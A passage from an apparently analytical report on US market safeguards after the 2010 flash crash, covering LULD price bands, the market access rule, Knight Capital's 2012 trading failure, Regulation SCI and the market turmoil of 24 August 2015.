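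The thresholds were only part of the problem. Two of the Dow's 30 companies, Procter & Gamble and 3M, briefly fell about 36% and 18%, and hundreds of smaller stocks and funds fell much further. Most of these falls would not have triggered a rule based on the average of a few large companies, at any sensible threshold.

### Five repairs

The table lists the new rules in the order in which the SEC first approved them.

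| Repair | Dates | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single stocks | Approved 10 June 2010, widened 10 September 2010 | Cause-independent |
| Clearer rules for cancelling trades | Approved 10 September 2010 | Cause-independent, but acts afterwards |
| Ban on stub quotes | Approved 8 November 2010, in force 6 December 2010 | Cause-specific |
| Market-wide thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% | Approved 31 May 2012 | Cause-independent |
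| LULD | Filed 5 April 2011, approved 31 May 2012, began 8 April 2013, permanent from 11 April 2019 | Cause-independent |

These five rules would limit what happened after a selling program like the one that started at 2:32 p.m., but none of them restricts such programs, so a fund could run the same one again.

The SEC (2010) approved trading pauses for single stocks on 10 June 2010, and the exchanges could begin using them the next day. Each pause applied on every exchange, which removed the problem of one exchange slowing down while the others carried on. But the first version covered only stocks in the S&P 500, although most of the securities with the wildest prices had been ETFs. In September, the SEC (2010) added some ETFs and the rest of the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large companies.

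The pauses had a more basic flaw because they began only after a trade at a bad price. The first sellers were therefore unprotected, and a single mistaken trade could halt a healthy stock. Posner, in *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, gives this flaw as the reason the exchanges went on to develop LULD.

In May 2010 the exchanges chose the 60% cut-off for cancelling trades after the crash, and CME was among those asking for uniform standards set in advance. The September rules made the process clearer, but a cancellation can still hurt someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a dealer buys a collapsing stock and immediately sells a related fund to reduce the risk. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the dealer is left with the sale and may lose heavily as prices recover.

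The rules on cancelling trades also did not fully match the price limits. When the SEC considered making LULD permanent, an industry group complained that exchanges could still cancel some trades within the permitted price range. The group wanted every trade within that range to stand.

Stub quotes arose from market makers' duty to quote at all times. A dealer who didn't want to trade could comply in name by bidding a penny or asking $100,000 (SEC, 2010). The new rules banned stub quotes by keeping the duty but requiring realistic quotes. Langton (2010), in *SEC approves new rule blocking market maker 'stub quotes'*, reports that the permitted distance from the best price ranged from 8% to 30%, depending on the circumstances. According to The Trade, a quote could move a further 1.5% away before the dealer had to replace it. With a best bid of $40.00 and the 8% limit, a market maker's new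 bid had to be at least $36.80, and could stay in place until it was 9.5% from the best bid.

The SEC received no comments on the proposed ban. The ban removed the one-cent bids but did not set a minimum price, because the permitted range moves with the best price in the market. If other buyers kept withdrawing, market makers could lower their bids step by step and still comply.

Under the new market-wide thresholds, all trading stops if the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. The first two halts last 15 minutes and apply only before 3:25 p.m., while a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The exchanges now recalculate the thresholds daily instead of quarterly. They also replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, in which a faulty price for one company has less effect.

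The S&P 500 fell about as far as the Dow on 6 May, so the new rule would almost certainly have stopped trading between 2:42 and 2:47 p.m. It is less clear that this would have helped. The halt would have come before the one-cent trades in Accenture, but it would also have interrupted the recovery, since the Dow regained most of its last plunge within about 90 seconds. Traders would have spent 15 minutes looking at prices near the bottom, and nobody knows whether that would have attracted buyers or frightened them.

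### How limit up-limit down works

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) prevents bad trades instead of reacting to them. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current rules and is the source for this description. The operators of the consolidated data feed calculate the price limits.

1. **Reference price.** They take the average price of a stock's eligible trades over the previous five minutes.
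2. **Updates.** Each reference price lasts at least 30 seconds. After that, a new one replaces it only if the two differ by at least 1%.
3. **Price bands.** They add a set percentage to the reference price and subtract the same percentage from it, rounding to the nearest cent. No exchange may allow a trade outside these two limits.
4. **Limit state.** If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell equals the lower band, or the highest bid equals the upper band, a 15-second clock starts. Trading can continue inside the bands.
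5. **Pause.** If traders neither fill nor cancel the quote at the band within 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops everywhere for five minutes.

The percentage depends on the stock's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains S&P 500 and Russell 1000 stocks and the more heavily traded ETFs and similar products. Tier 2 contains the other stocks and funds that LULD covers, including all funds that use borrowing or derivatives to multiply their returns.

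| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

The percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day for all Tier 1 stocks and for the cheaper Tier 2 stocks. Cheap stocks have wider bands because a ten-cent change is 20% of the price of a 50-cent stock but only 0.1% of the price of a $100 stock.

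A limit can ignore the cause of a price move, but it needs a sound estimate of the normal price, and at the start of the day there are no recent trades to average. The first reference price is therefore the opening price on the stock's main exchange, or the previous day's close if the stock opens with quotes but no trade. An earlier method for stocks that opened without a trade produced misleading reference prices, and so halted stocks at the wrong levels. Pauses dropped sharply after the exchanges changed that method.

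When the SEC (2019) made the plan permanent, it explained that wider percentage bands let through more bad trades but stop less trading that reflects real news. The plan originally doubled the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, when prices move most. The bands then narrowed suddenly at 9:45 a.m., and quotes that traders had not adjusted in time were at or beyond the limit. More than a fifth of all limit states and pauses came in the next five minutes.

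The exchanges proposed to drop the wider price bands that applied for a quarter of an hour each morning. Their own data suggested that the number of stocks entering a limit state during that period could rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, but they expected traders to adapt, and the SEC accepted the risk.

### A $25 stock

If a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $25.00, five per cent of that is $1.25, so the bands are $23.75 and $26.25.

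Suppose the five-minute average price falls to $24.80. That is only 0.8% below the reference price, so the bands don't change. When the average reaches $24.60, the difference is 1.6%, so the reference price changes to $24.60 and the new bands are $23.37 and $25.83.

Suppose buyers become scarce while the bands are still at their first level, and the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75. The stock enters a limit state. If someone buys the whole offer within 15 seconds, normal trading continues. This is the usual outcome, since studies the SEC cited in 2019 found that more than 90% of limit states ended in under five seconds. If nobody buys and the seller does not cancel, trading in the stock pauses.

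Trading then restarts through an auction on the stock's main exchange. The exchange collects orders and looks for a single price at which most of them can trade. If it cannot find one within the permitted range, it extends the auction and widens the range. Since November 2017, other exchanges have had to wait for this auction, a change that followed the repeated pauses of August 2015.

A stock is in a straddle state if, for example, the best bid is $23.50 and the best offer is $26.00. The bid is below the lower band of $23.75, so nobody can sell to a waiting buyer until someone bids at least that much. The offer is inside the bands, so a buyer can still pay $26.00 and the 15-second clock does not start. Some securities spend much of the day in this state.

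The bands follow the price, so they limit the speed of a fall but not its total size. By a rough calculation, a Tier 1 stock that trades evenly and loses 1.5% every minute just stays inside the bands, because its five-minute average is about 4% above the current price and the wait for an update adds at most one percentage point to that gap. At that rate the stock would lose about 36% in half an hour without triggering a trading pause. Procter & Gamble lost that much on 6 May, but most of its fall took only minutes, which is far too fast for the bands to follow.

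### The penny trades under LULD

In the earlier example, a stock has bids for 100 shares at $40.00 and 100 at $39.90, and below them only a stub quote at one cent. Before the 2010 reforms, a market order to sell 300 shares would have sold the last 100 at one cent each. Other sell orders behind it would also have traded at one cent.

Under LULD, with a reference price of $40.00, the lower band is $38.00. The first 200 shares sell as before. The remaining 100 cannot trade at one cent and can be offered for no less than $38.00. An offer at that price puts the stock into a limit state. Further sell orders may join the queue at $38.00 but cannot push the price lower.

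In Berman's example, the bids stayed at the stub price for ten seconds or a little more. If buyers returned as quickly under LULD, they might take the shares at $38.00 before the 15 seconds ran out, and trading would not pause. If they took longer, trading would pause for five minutes and reopen through an auction. Either way, nobody could sell for a penny in the meantime. A seller of 100 shares would get $200 less at the lower band than at the reference price, compared with $3,999 less at the stub quote.

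LULD also prevents one-cent trades, whereas under the pauses of June 2010 they took place and the exchanges then had to decide whether to cancel them. Because these trades never happen under LULD, they cannot trigger more stop-loss orders or lower the average used to calculate the next bands. This protection does not depend on the ban on stub quotes, and would work just as well if the absurd bid came from a typing error or a faulty program.

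The example involves one stock, but on 6 May hundreds of securities fell at once. Many traders estimate the value of an ETF from the prices of the stocks it holds, and widespread pauses remove some of those prices, as happened in August 2015.

### What LULD leaves out

LULD does not cover options, even though several options exchanges had to cancel trades after the 2010 crash. It also excludes rights and warrants, which let their holders buy shares from a company at a set price. The single-stock pauses had left these out too.

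The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) plan applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., New York time. Trading outside those hours originally had no price bands, although fewer people trade then and a large order can move a price further. In May 2026 the committee that runs LULD was working on price bands for overnight trading and intended to file for them separately.

LULD also does not apply to futures, which the CFTC oversees, so it could not have slowed the E-mini's fall on 6 May and would not slow a similar fall today. If a fall begins in futures, as it did then, the first automatic limit to take effect is still one that the Chicago exchange sets for itself.

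## Market access controls, Knight Capital and Regulation SCI

LULD and the market-wide halts act on orders that have already reached an exchange. The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and it was in force on 1 August 2012, when a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital sent out millions of unwanted orders and cost the firm more than $460 million. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which sets standards for the technology of exchanges and other core market systems but does not cover brokers like Knight.

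### Orders that nobody checked

Every order on an exchange carries the identifier of the broker responsible for it. By 2009 many brokers let hedge funds and other fast traders send orders under the broker's identifier. With direct market access, the customer's orders pass through the broker's computers, while with sponsored access they go straight to the exchange, which saves time for firms that trade in under a millisecond. Some brokers offered what traders called naked access, running no checks on sponsored orders and relying on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

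The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of US share trading. That figure came from a consultancy by way of a newspaper. A broker that wrote to the SEC put the share between 10% and 38%.

Brokers risked owing money for trades they did not know about. The SEC gave the example of a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the program malfunctions and nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

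Smaller errors had already happened. In September 2008, mistaken orders from one firm briefly drove Google's shares down by as much as 93%. A year later, the broker Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a smaller broker that traded through it went far over its credit limit. In January 2010, erroneous trades cut the share price of the chip designer Rambus by about 35%.

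The SEC proposed the rule that same month, more than three months before the crash of 6 May, so it is a partial exception to the pattern of rules that follow disasters. Officials based the proposal on minor incidents and on calculations of the damage a larger one could do. When they adopted the rule in November, they cited the crash as an example of how fast trouble can spread, though the official account of the crash did not list naked access as a cause.

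### What the rule requires

A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. Its systems must reject any order that would exceed the relevant limit, counting orders that have not yet traded. If a customer with a $1 million limit has $900,000 of open buy orders, the system must reject a further buy order for $200,000, because all the orders could trade before anyone had time to react. Some firms asked the SEC to count only completed trades. The SEC refused, but it lets brokers discount open orders if a reasonable model shows that only some of them are likely to trade.

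Brokers must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. A trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 might type 2 shares at $2,000, and comparing the order with the current price would catch the error. Brokers have to check orders over a short period as well as one at a time, since a faulty program can send thousands of orders that each look normal.

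Other required controls deal with legal compliance. A broker's systems must stop orders that break rules on short selling or trading halts, keep unauthorised people off the trading systems, and send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

The broker must control all these checks itself, except some legal ones that it may delegate to a customer that is also a registered broker. Several firms argued that exchanges were better placed to run the checks. The SEC allowed exchanges to offer extra checks but kept the main responsibility with brokers. This helps in practice because a broker can add up a customer's orders across all exchanges, while an exchange sees only the orders sent to it.

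At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The rule contains almost no numbers. It requires "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls, because a broker serving small investors needs different ones from a broker serving high-speed traders. The limits are only as tight as each broker chooses to make them. A broker has a reason to choose carefully, because it bears the loss if its own trading goes wrong, but it also loses business if its checks are slow or reject good orders.

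Several firms wanted the SEC to regulate only naked access, where the risk seemed greatest. The SEC replied that computers could malfunction or people could make mistakes whenever a broker sent orders, including for its own account. It expected the rule to change little at brokers trading for themselves or handling customers' orders in the traditional way, since most already had suitable controls.

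The rule's ban on naked access addresses one cause of failure, while its credit and capital limits apply whatever the cause. The distinction mattered in 2012 because Knight's failure happened inside a broker's own systems and did not involve naked access. The SEC had expected to find good controls there already.

Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from 14 July 2011, but the SEC gave them until 30 November 2011 to comply with the requirement for credit and capital limits. Both dates were well before Knight's failure.

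### Knight's 45 minutes

Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the agency's case, describes the failure in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The program had to count the shares it had already traded so that it could stop when it had filled the customer's order.

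In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed shares to a different part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change, so it did not discover the fault.

Seven years later, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would send the order through the new programme on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server that still had only the old code.

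Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

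After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 small customer orders with the flag set and started Power Peg for each one. The server kept rapidly sending orders to the market, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information did not reach the router.

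Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse because Power Peg was then the only code on those servers that would respond to the flag, and further customer orders activated it there too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. It had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

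In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and helped move the price by more than 5%. In 37 of these, it accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors therefore got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. Knight probably also added to its own loss, because its buying and short selling pushed prices against it before it had to close its positions.

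The failure was still bounded. Knight lost its independence, combining with the trading firm GETCO the following July, but the market kept working. The new rule deserves little credit for this, because Knight's staff, not an automatic limit, stopped the orders after first trying the wrong remedy. Limits on stock prices were a poor defence against this kind of fault, since a firm can lose huge sums through millions of trades that are each close to the market price.

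### Controls in the wrong place

Knight had many controls, but few of them could have stopped its router. The table compares the main requirements of the market access rule with what the SEC found at Knight.

| Requirement | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed a capital limit for the whole firm | Limits for some trading groups, which ignored open orders, and no automatic limit for the firm |
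| Reject mistaken and duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached the router, but no adequate checks on what came out of it |
| Manage the risks of sending orders to the market | No written procedures for installing code on the router or for responding to a serious incident |
| Keep a written description of controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| Review regularly whether controls work | Reviews that did not consider a fault in the router |
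| Certify compliance each year | A signed statement that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight checked for mistaken orders too early in the chain. It examined customers' orders as they arrived, and the 212 orders were sensible. The errors arose afterwards, when the router turned them into millions of orders. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the problem quickly, but Knight did not do so.

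One price check did cover the router's orders, keeping them within 9.5% of the best market price at the time the customer's order reached the router. But it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. Even where it applied, it could not stop an excessive number of orders at ordinary prices.

Knight's capital limits were not connected to anything that could enforce them. Trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account with a $2 million limit. On 1 August, most of the unwanted trades ended up there. If the position grew at an even pace to its final $6.65 billion, it passed the account's limit in about a second, but the router kept sending orders. A sensible limit for the whole firm would have been far higher, but at the same pace, even a $500 million limit linked to the router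 would have stopped it in under four minutes.

Knight instead relied on people watching a screen. Its main monitoring tool showed positions after the trades took place. It gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it did that morning. Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening, but could not quickly tell where it came from because the holding account mixed trades from several sources.

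Knight already had a better control in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down automatically if they exceeded a set limit on profits and losses.

### A warning ten months earlier

In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems with made-up data. One trading desk kept using the test data by mistake when the market opened on Monday, and its automated quotes lost the firm nearly $7.5 million.

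Knight responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a list of recovery steps. These repairs were reasonable, but Knight did not ask whether another system might send bad orders for a different reason. The SEC said Knight limited itself to "changes designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

Knight's two failures are the clearest evidence so far for the view that repairing one failure at a time protects only against failures already seen. The October and August faults had little in common except that both sent unwanted orders to the market. Fixing the stale test data could not prevent the August failure, but a firm-wide capital limit might have contained both. This is only one firm's experience, though, and the law already required such a limit. Knight's failure is therefore stronger evidence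 that its repairs were too narrow and its compliance inadequate than that the rule was badly designed.

The annual certification did not expose the gap either. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance, business and technology staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that the controls worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012 after receiving a report in which eight senior employees gave similar assurances. The SEC accepted that the certificate's faulty wording was unintentional and that the chief executive believed the firm complied. Having to sign gives senior managers a reason to ask questions, but the value of the certification depends on the quality of the underlying review.

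### The first case under the rule

In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost, so it probably deterred much less than the loss itself did. The case mattered more for how the SEC interpreted a rule with few specific requirements.

The SEC treated a check on orders as inadequate if a later system could still create errors. A broker that splits orders in its router therefore needs controls on what the router sends out. The SEC also confirmed that monitoring trades after they happen cannot replace an automatic limit on orders.

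The SEC applied the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access to software installation, old code and emergency instructions, none of which the rule mentions. It found that a simple double-check of the installation, a retest of Power Peg in 2005 or a system for reading the warning emails could have prevented the failure. It also found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

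The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to compare their controls with the findings, including whether they could halt a system that behaved abnormally. Because Knight settled, no court ruled on whether the SEC had read the rule correctly, but few brokers would want to challenge that reading in court.

Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine how it developed software, set capital limits and responded to incidents. It had not carried out this broad review after the October 2011 loss.

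### The voluntary reviews of exchange technology

Exchanges also had a history of technical failures, and for more than two decades the SEC supervised their systems through a voluntary programme. The SEC set out the programme's principles in policy statements in 1989 and 1991, after the 1987 crash had exposed the limits of the markets' computers. Its staff inspected systems in nine areas, such as capacity planning, security and preparation for emergencies, and recommended improvements. Participants were supposed to report serious faults and major changes to their systems.

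All the active stock exchanges and clearinghouses took part in the programme, as did FINRA. It had some success, and SEC staff partly credited it with giving the exchanges enough capacity to handle trading in October 1997. But the SEC could not force participants to follow its recommendations. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that participants had sometimes not carried them out properly, and urged the SEC to make the standards compulsory.

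The SEC proposed to do so in March 2013, more than eight years later, after a series of embarrassing failures. *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2023), the SEC's later proposal to extend the rules, lists several that the agency had cited, including the crash of 6 May 2010, hackers' entry into some of Nasdaq's computer networks in 2011, and two troubled share offerings in 2012.

In the first of those offerings, a software bug disrupted the exchange operator BATS's sale of its own shares to the public. In the second, problems with Nasdaq's systems delayed the start of trading in Facebook. UBS reported a loss of $356 million on Facebook. Knight, whose own software failed a few months later, was among the firms that claimed losses of $30 million to $35 million. Nasdaq later set up a $62 million scheme to compensate some of its members.

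Knight's failure was also part of the background to the new rules. The SEC held a public discussion of trading technology two months later, and the advocacy group Better Markets cited Knight, along with BATS and Facebook, when it wrote to the agency about the proposed rules.

More failures followed while the SEC was considering the comments. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), which adopted the final rules, describes these among others:

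| Date | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2013 | Software bug at the Chicago Board Options Exchange | Opening delayed by more than three hours |
| 22 August 2013 | Overload at the processor that merges quotes for Nasdaq-listed shares | No trading in those shares for more than three hours |
| 16 September 2013 | Software upgrade at the processor for options prices | No options trading for about 20 minutes |
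| 1 November 2013 | Surge of orders at Nasdaq's options market | Market closed for the rest of the day, more than five hours |
| 7 November 2013 | Network failure affecting a system for trading unlisted shares | No trading in unlisted shares for more than three and a half hours |

On 22 August, a small fault spread until trading in every Nasdaq-listed stock stopped on all exchanges, although most of the exchanges' own systems were working. By Nasdaq's account, another exchange, NYSE Arca, connected to and disconnected from the price processor more than 20 times and sent a stream of quotes with incorrect stock symbols. Traffic reached 26 times its usual level and exceeded the processor's capacity. A software flaw then prevented a backup from taking over.

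On 30 October 2014 a hardware failure affected the processors that handle prices for other listed shares and for options. Their operator switched to a second data centre, the exchanges reconnected, and normal service resumed. The SEC wanted to require this kind of recovery but had not yet adopted the new rules. Some operators were evidently improving without them, perhaps because they had watched Nasdaq's difficulties or knew the rules were coming.

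### What Regulation SCI requires

Regulation SCI took effect in February 2015. It covers the stock and options exchanges, FINRA, clearinghouses and the processors of consolidated price data. It also covers the larger alternative trading systems, which are private venues, usually run by brokers, that match buyers with sellers. For listed shares, one of these systems is covered if it handles at least 1% of all trading by value, or at least 5% in any one stock and 0.25% overall. The SEC estimated in its proposal that the rules would cover 44 organisations. By 2023 they also applied to certain competing suppliers of consolidated price data, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Major New Cybersecurity Rules for Market Participants*.

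Each covered organisation must have written policies that give its systems enough capacity, security and resilience to keep a fair and orderly market running. Its plans for a major disaster must aim to restore trading by the next business day and critical systems within two hours. Critical systems, such as the price processors, are those that the whole market depends on and that may have no substitute. A fault in a price feed disrupted trading again in 2024.

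Backup systems are of limited use if customers cannot connect to them, so the rules require exchanges to choose some of their members to take part in regular tests, and to coordinate the tests across the industry.

When a system fails, breaks a rule or suffers an intrusion, the organisation must begin to correct the problem and tell the SEC. It must also tell affected members, or all members if the event is major. The current rules, as published in eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, require prompt notice of which systems a fault has affected, followed by a fuller description once the details are known. The organisation can report failures and intrusions with little or no impact quarterly, within 30 days of the end of the quarter. For more serious events, it must state on the SEC's *Form SCI* how many parties may have lost money and estimate the total.

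Qualified people who can judge the systems objectively must review them at least once a year. Organisations also report important system changes to the SEC every quarter. The agency first proposed 30 days' notice before each such change, but dropped this after firms complained about the cost. It also abandoned a plan to give its staff direct access to the systems.

These rules don't guarantee that systems will work. The SEC cited Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor who said at its 2012 discussion that nobody can build unsinkable ships or unfailable software. That is a good reason to plan for recovery as well as prevention.

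Regulation SCI does not fully match either type of repair. Most of it aims to make failures rarer through better engineering, without targeting a particular fault. Its recovery targets come closest to a cause-independent limit, because they are meant to cap the length of any outage, whether from a software bug, an attack or a flood. But unlike automatic trading halts, they depend on staff and backup systems performing well during the outage.

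The SEC has enforced Regulation SCI's duty to report intrusions. The law firm Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Charges Against Exchange for Alleged Failure to Inform SEC* describes a case that began in April 2021, when an exchange group investigated an intrusion through its remote-access system. Its security staff took four days to tell its legal and compliance staff, and the group then decided that the intrusion was minor enough for the quarterly report. Two days later, SEC staff contacted the group on their own initiative while looking into similar weaknesses elsewhere. According to Global Relay's *SEC Reg SCI*, the group was ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, and the SEC accused it of causing nine of its subsidiaries to break the rules.

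The intrusion reached only one device, so the case provides little evidence about whether Regulation SCI prevents serious outages. But it shows that a reporting rule can fail inside a company before anyone decides whether to notify the regulator. Similarly, the people at Knight who received the 97 emails did not treat them as a warning.

### Why the SEC left brokers out

The SEC knew the new rules would not cover firms like Knight. The New York Stock Exchange asked it to include market makers and other brokers that trade against customers' orders or match them internally. ITG, a broker with its own trading venue, thought it arbitrary to regulate venues like its own but not the market makers and order-routing firms whose failures could do more damage. KCG, formed from Knight and GETCO, wanted a narrower rule centred on services essential to the market.

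All of these firms stood to gain from their proposals. An exchange competes with brokers that execute trades elsewhere, and KCG would have had to pay for compliance if the SEC had extended the rule to brokers. But ITG had a point, since a trading venue with 1% of the market came under Regulation SCI while a broker with Knight's 10% did not.

The SEC gave several reasons for its choice. It wanted to start with roughly the same organisations that had taken part in the voluntary programme, because failures in their systems posed the greatest risk to the market. Compliance would be expensive, so the SEC preferred to expand coverage gradually. It also thought that getting rules in place for the main exchanges was more important than waiting for a broader package. It said it would watch how the market access rule worked and might extend the new requirements to brokers later.

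The last reason is open to question, because the SEC rejected a similar argument from private trading venues, which said that, as brokers, they were already subject to the market access rule. The SEC replied that the rule dealt mainly with errors in sending orders, while Regulation SCI also dealt with capacity, security and recovery. That reply applies equally to brokers without a trading venue. The SEC's better argument was that a venue is itself a market, and that investors may lose a source of liquidity when it closes.

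The omission matters more for some kinds of failure than others, and it may not matter much for a repeat of Knight's. The market access rule already required the most valuable protection, a capital limit that would have reduced the loss, but Knight had failed to put one in place. After the Knight case, the SEC could also treat careless software installation as a violation. Regulation SCI would have added outside notice, regular system reviews and testing with other firms.

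The gap is more serious when a broker's systems stop working. The market access rule prevents bad orders from going out, but it does not help customers who cannot submit orders, as happened to some investors in both 1987 and 1997. FINRA requires brokers to have emergency plans, but the SEC noted in 2014 that these plans did not have to meet Regulation SCI's recovery times or include joint testing.

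### The 2023 proposal and its withdrawal

In March 2023 the SEC proposed to extend Regulation SCI to the largest brokers. The commissioners split 3–2, with Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda against, according to the law firm Sidley's *US Securities and Exchange Commission Proposes Three Rules Related to Cybersecurity* (2023).

A broker would have come under the rules if it met either of two tests, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2023). The first was holding at least 5% of the total assets of all US brokers in two of the previous four quarters. The second was handling at least 10% of average daily trading by value in listed shares, options, US government bonds or federal agency bonds in four of the previous six months. The SEC expected five firms, each with more than $300 billion in assets, to meet the asset test, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes to Expand Reg SCI*.

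Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, right at the proposed threshold, so the rules might have covered it in some months and not in others. A somewhat smaller broker with the same faulty router would not have been covered at all. The asset test was even less suited to firms like Knight, which can trade huge amounts without holding much at any one time.

One of the proposed duties closely matched Knight's problem. According to the SEC's summary, covered organisations would have had to keep an inventory of their systems and manage each one throughout its life. A firm that did this properly might have noticed that Power Peg was still on its servers nine years after the firm stopped using it.

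To support the proposal, the SEC cited March 2020, when exchanges handled record trading at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic without the technical failures of earlier years. Some observers, including FINRA, partly credited Regulation SCI. This is plausible but hard to test, because the exchanges had also spent years expanding their capacity for commercial reasons. FINRA is also not a neutral observer, since it is subject to the rules and helps enforce market regulation.

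The extension never took effect because the SEC withdrew the Regulation SCI proposal (88 FR 23146, 14 April 2023) as of 17 June 2025. SEC (2025) lists it among 14 withdrawn proposals. Another would have required brokers to adopt cybersecurity policies and report significant incidents.

To extend Regulation SCI to brokers, the SEC would have to start again with a new proposal. The market access rule therefore remains the main SEC safeguard against a broker's faulty trading program, as it was when Knight's router failed.

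## How the safeguards performed when tested, 2015 to 2025

By the summer of 2015, nearly all the rules that followed the 2010 crash and Knight's loss were in force. Over the next decade, two market panics and a fault in the price bands tested them. Similar rules in China and Europe were also tested.

### 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, US markets opened after heavy selling in Asia. E-mini futures had already fallen 5%, the most CME then allowed before the opening, and CME paused them from 9:25 a.m. until shares opened at 9:30. SPY, a heavily traded ETF that follows the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price, and it ended the day down 4.2%. These figures come from an SEC staff research note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

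Before August 24, 2015, LULD had handled trouble in single stocks but never a steep fall in the whole market. It paused trading 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) reported for the New York Stock Exchange in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*. About 83% of the pauses were in ETFs and similar products. The SEC, whose count differed slightly, found those pauses in 327 funds, while 80% of funds had none, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

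Wilson and colleagues thought the pauses had probably dampened price swings. The exchanges also cancelled very few trades, whereas in 2010 they had cancelled trades in 326 securities. But 657 securities, including 320 funds, fell more than 20% below Friday's close at some point.

Funds suffered most because of how dealers price them. A fund's shares are worth roughly as much as the investments it holds. If the shares trade below that value, a dealer can buy them, sell the same investments and keep the difference, which pushes the share price back up. The dealer can do this only if it knows what the investments are worth and can sell them.

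On 24 August dealers often could do neither. The New York Stock Exchange opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. LULD had paused other stocks. Suppose a fund holds ten stocks in equal amounts and was worth $100 on Friday. Six have opened 5% lower and four are not trading. If each of those four could be down by 0% to 20%, the fund is worth between $89 and $97. A cautious dealer bids less than $89 or does not bid at all. A wave of market orders then uses up the few remaining bids and drives the fund's price to its lower band, so LULD pauses the fund too. Other dealers who had been using that fund to offset their risks can no longer do so.

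In the first half hour, the New York Stock Exchange filled more than six times as many shares through market orders as in an average July session. Many of those orders had probably started as small investors' stop-loss orders.

Missing prices can't explain every discount, though. QQQ, a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, also traded well below the value of its holdings for several minutes, although every Nasdaq stock had opened on time.

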